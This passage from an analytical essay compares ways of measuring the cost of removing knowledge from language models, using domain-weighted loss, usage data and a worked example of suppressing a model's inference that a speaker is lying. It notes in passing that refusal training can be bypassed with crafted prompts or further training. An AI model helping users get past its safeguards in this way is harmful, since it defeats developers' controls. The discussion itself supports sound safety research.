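Domain loss is sensitive to the choice of boundary, as the gender example shows, and automatic classifiers can draw it badly. Shilov and colleagues note that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Averaging the loss increase over all flagged documents could therefore greatly understate the increase on the hazardous ones.

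Even when domains are well defined, their losses don't show which removal matters more. A loss of 1 bit per token on medicine counts the same as an equal loss on the timetables of a closed railway. Anyone who wants medicine to count for more has to choose how much more weight to give it.

### When the domain is the target

Some removals are meant to make a model bad at something. Rathi and Radford want ability in the removed domain to be as low as possible and other abilities to stay close to those of an unmodified model. Shilov and colleagues have a similar goal. When this is the goal, a rise in loss on the target is the benefit, and counting it as a cost would assign the highest cost to the most successful removal.

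The cost is then the damage to everything the developer wanted to keep. Some of what the developer wanted to keep is in adjacent domains, which is why Rathi and Radford tested biology after filtering out medicine. In the Wikipedia experiments, the damage to adjacent domains was sometimes much larger than the damage to unrelated text.

The target domain can also include uses worth keeping. Rathi and Radford want models to help with biology research but not with making biological weapons, and a page about how a virus infects cells could be relevant to both. Shilov and colleagues observe that many concepts have harmful and beneficial uses that are hard to separate. If an evaluator labels all of virology as the target, the loss of knowledge useful for vaccine research will count as successful removal. A better test would have separate sets of harmful and harmless virology questions.

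Domain loss can also overstate how well a removal worked. Rathi and Radford warn that it favors filters that never train a model to predict the target tokens, because these filters directly affect that loss. They therefore also tested their largest models with questions.

### One formula for both measures

The average and the domain loss are both weighted sums. Divide all the text that matters into *n* domains that don't overlap, and let dᵢ be the loss increase on the *i*th domain. Give each domain a weight wᵢ of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1. Then:

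cost = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

The cost of suppression can be defined as a weighted average of the loss increases in each domain. Weighting each domain by its share of a web corpus gives the average loss increase on that corpus, while putting all the weight on one domain gives that domain's loss increase. When the developer wants to damage a target domain, that domain gets a weight of 0, and the uses the developer wants to keep share all the weight.

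If the target instead gets a negative weight, because damaging it is a benefit, the weighted average could hide serious harm to ordinary medicine when the removal is very thorough. Rathi and Radford, and Shilov and colleagues, avoid this by plotting the loss on the target against the loss on text they want to preserve.

The formula counts every added bit of loss in a domain equally, whether or not it changes an answer. An evaluator with good tests for each domain could use the drops in test scores instead, but would face the same problem of choosing weights.

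### How the choice of weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose a developer is considering two removals, A and B, each of which changes the model's loss in only one domain. Removal A affects a domain that is rare on the web but popular with users, while removal B affects one that is common on the web but unpopular with users.

| | Removal A | Removal B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of web text | 0.2% | 5% |
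| Share of use | 10% | 2% |
| Loss increase in the domain (bits per token) | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Cost weighted by web share | 0.0016 | 0.0025 |
| Cost weighted by use | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| Largest domain increase | 0.8 | 0.05 |

By web share, B costs about 1.6 times as much as A. By use, A costs 80 times as much as B.

A developer unsure which weights to trust could mix the two. If actual use gets a fraction *t* of the weight and web share gets the rest, the combined loss is 0.0016 + 0.0784*t* for A and 0.0025 − 0.0015*t* for B. These are equal when *t* is about 0.011, so anyone who gives actual use more than about 1% of the weight should treat A as the removal with the higher loss.

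Multiplying each domain's share of use by the value of a correct answer could reverse the ranking again. The damage in domain B would then count for more than the damage in domain A if a correct answer in B were worth more than 80 times as much as one in A. This might be true if A were about celebrity gossip and B were about treating poisoning.

The last row of the table gives the worst case, which is the largest increase in loss in any single domain. If we don't know how someone will use the model, this is the most their loss could rise. Using this measure protects people with unusual needs, but it brings back the boundary problem in an extreme form. If evaluators divide the text finely enough, almost any removal will greatly increase the loss on some tiny domain.

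A compromise is to assume that no domain should get a weight of more than *k* times its share of web text. The highest possible cost is then the average increase in loss over the worst-affected 1/*k* of the text. When *k* is 1, this is the ordinary average. If a removal raises loss by 1 bit in 0.1% of the text and nowhere else, the cost is 0.001 bits when *k* is 1, 0.01 bits when *k* is 10, and 1 bit when *k* is 1,000. A developer can calculate this without knowing exactly who will use the model or for what, but someone still has to choose *k*.

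### What people ask AI systems

Data on chatbot use show that the gap between web share and use share can be large. The table applies three real shares to a hypothetical removal that raises loss on software by 0.5 bits per token and has no other effect. The Claude figure is for February 2026 and comes from The Decoder (2026), a technology news site.

| What the share describes | Software's share | Weighted cost (bits per token) |
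|---|---|---|
| Web text (Wettig and colleagues) | 2.3% | 0.012 |
| ChatGPT messages (Chatterji and colleagues) | 4.2% | 0.021 |
| Claude.ai use (The Decoder) | 35% | 0.175 |

The same removal raises average loss about 15 times as much when we weight by Claude.ai use as when we weight by web text. The categories don't match exactly, since a web page about software might be an advertisement, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Chatterji and colleagues compare their figure with an earlier estimate of 33% for work-related Claude conversations, and attribute the difference partly to the two products having different users. Usage weights therefore depend on the product and its users, so a developer can't simply borrow them from another company.

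The share of use in each domain also changes over time. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, analyzed OpenAI's classifications of a million ChatGPT messages a month. Programming, mathematics and data analysis together fell from 13.5% of messages in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026, and work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. If removing a concept raised loss only in programming, mathematics and data analysis, the use-weighted increase in loss would be about three times as large with the 2024 shares as with the 2026 shares.

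This decline doesn't show that people stopped needing help with code. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers the same messages and warns that they probably underrepresent technical use, because they exclude organizations' accounts and Codex, its coding agent. Chatterji and colleagues suggested that programmers had moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT. A developer whose model serves both ChatGPT and Codex would need to combine data from both.

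Different samples of the same product can also give different figures. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that requests for information made up 18.3% of messages in June 2025 in the new data, but about 24% in the paper by Chatterji and colleagues, although OpenAI used the same classification instructions for both. An error of this size would matter when comparing two removals with similar costs, but it would not affect the choice between A and B, whose use-weighted costs differ by a factor of 80.

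A share of messages isn't quite the right weight for a loss per token, because some answers are much longer than others. In Anthropic's June data, work conversations that built an app typically used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while those that produced an explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. Weighting by conversations counts the two kinds equally, even though a typical app-building conversation has at least 15 times as many tokens as a typical explanation.

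A deeper limitation of use data is that people mostly ask for things they know a chatbot can do. Chatterji and colleagues found that each cohort of ChatGPT users went on to use it more over time. They think this was partly because the models improved and partly because people discovered new uses. A developer who had removed an ability in 2023 might have measured almost no increase in use-weighted loss because few people had found a use for that ability yet.

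### Weighting by value

Weighting by share of use gives a request for a birthday rhyme the same weight as a question about chest pain. Almost everyone would agree that the chest pain question matters more, but there is no standard way to measure how much more.

Wages are one way to estimate the value of work-related conversations. Anthropic matched such conversations to occupations and found that those about better-paid work generally used more tokens. For example, marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Weighting by tokens might therefore partly account for value.

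Weighting by tokens would make pharmacy, for example, look unimportant, even though a short wrong answer about a dose could kill someone. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

Ranking domains by wages would put pharmacy higher, but it leaves out use outside work. About 35% of conversations in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products were personal on weekdays, and just under half were at weekends, when people asked more medical questions and sought more emotional support. Chatterji and colleagues cite a study that asked people to make choices that showed how much they would pay for generative AI. It estimated that American consumers gained at least $97 billion in 2024 beyond what they paid. Researchers could in principle use this method to value one domain at a time.

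Value can also vary between people who make similar requests. In its March report on Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that more experienced users attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get successful responses. A removal that mainly affected their work could do more harm than that work's share of conversations suggests.

None of these methods handles rare mistakes with very large consequences. Branwen points out that one bad decision can put someone in prison. This is a reason to give some rare uses far more weight than their frequency suggests, but developers would still need a way to decide which ones. For medicine or fraud, a developer could estimate the harm from a wrong answer. The estimate would be rough, but much better than the estimate of importance implied by weighting by web share.

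### Suppressing the inference that a speaker is lying

Suppose a developer doesn't want a chatbot to judge whether its users are lying, because a false accusation could insult an honest person or make them lose an insurance claim. The developer suppresses the inference "this speaker is lying" wherever it occurs. But that inference also helps the model do things people want.

Fraud detection is one of them. Suppose someone pastes in an email about an unpaid delivery fee and asks whether it is genuine. The right answer is "This is a scam", but the edit has lowered the probability of "scam" from 0.6 to 0.15. The loss on that word rises by 2 bits. If the full answer has 50 tokens and the others are unaffected, the average loss over the answer rises by only 0.04 bits per token. Yet the model now usually fails to give a warning that it usually gave before the edit.

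Understanding fiction also depends on recognizing lies. A reader who takes every character in a detective story at their word won't understand why the inspector goes back to check the butler's alibi. Following Branwen's example of a dozen dinner guests scheming for power requires the same kind of inference. People also ask for advice about partners and friends who may be deceiving them.

The next table compares the cost of suppression for these three uses under different weights, in bits per token. The web shares for fiction and relationships are Wettig and colleagues' figures for literature and social life, and the 1.9% share of use is Chatterji and colleagues' figure for relationships and personal reflection. The other shares and all the loss increases are invented. The last column counts an answer about a scam as 20 times as valuable as any other answer.

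| Wanted use | Web share | Use share | Loss increase | Cost by web share | Cost by use | Cost by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting scams | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.04 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| Fiction | 4.9% | 3% | 0.02 | 0.00098 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Relationships | 4.8% | 1.9% | 0.01 | 0.00048 | 0.00019 | 0.00019 |
| Total | | | | 0.00148 | 0.00099 | 0.00479 |

(The value weights add up to slightly more than 1, which doesn't affect comparisons within that column.)

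When domains are weighted by their share of web text, fiction accounts for about two thirds of the increase in loss and scams for almost none. Scams account for a fifth of the increase when domains are weighted by use, and more than four fifths when they are weighted by value. A developer who looked only at the web-weighted average might try to reduce the damage to fiction and leave the most harmful failure, the one on scams, in place.

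The table leaves out the replies that the developer wanted to prevent. If replies that challenge a user's honesty make up 0.2% of use and their loss rises by 0.5 bits per token, including them would add 0.001 bits to the use-weighted sum. This would double the sum, even though the developer intended that part of the increase.

The real increase in loss might be much smaller than these figures. Scam emails often have odd web addresses and demand immediate payment, so a model might recognize them without inferring anything about the sender's honesty. Novels sometimes state that a character lied. The developer would have to measure how often such clues are enough for scams and for stories separately, because loss could rise much more on one than on the other.

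The developer could also leave the inference in place and train the model not to accuse its users, which should preserve most of the wanted uses. Rathi and Radford point out that people can easily get around such training with carefully written prompts or further training. That is a serious problem if the model knows how to make a weapon, but much less is at stake if a user deliberately gets a chatbot to call them a liar.

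### Whether suppression must reduce useful capability

The claim that suppressing an inference necessarily reduces useful capability means something different under each measure. Under average loss, the claim is true for an ideal predictor whenever the concept carries information that the predictor can't get elsewhere. But the increase in loss could be too small to matter, and it could come entirely from useless text, such as spam.

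An ideal predictor that loses the concept must have higher domain loss, because the domain is by definition the text where the concept helps prediction. The claim that removing the concept raises domain loss is therefore almost circular. The increase also doesn't show that the lost ability was useful, since the domain might be instructions for making a nerve agent.

If only wanted uses have weight, the claim is true for an ideal predictor when the concept adds information about at least one of them, which seems likely for lying. It is false if the concept helps only with things nobody should be doing. Shilov and colleagues remark that harmful and beneficial uses are often entangled. This suggests that many removals will increase the loss on wanted uses, but we can't tell from it how large the increase will be.

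Real models can also improve on wanted uses after a removal. In the illustrative loss increases for the three ways of removing biology from Wikipedia, suppose that biology is unwanted and gets a weight of 0. If other text keeps its usual proportions, the weak filter lowers the weighted average loss by about 0.03 bits per token. If some biology is wanted and its loss rises as much as that of other biology, the average improves only if the wanted biology has less than about 2.5% of the weight. Under the strict filter, which also removed the adjacent subjects, the improvement disappears once those subjects have more than about a tenth of the weight.

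With a fixed training budget, every document takes the place of another, so removing text that nobody needs can make a model more useful. A defender of the claim could reply that the developer might have kept the biology and paid for more training, which would have improved the model on everything. That is fair if money and computing power are unlimited.
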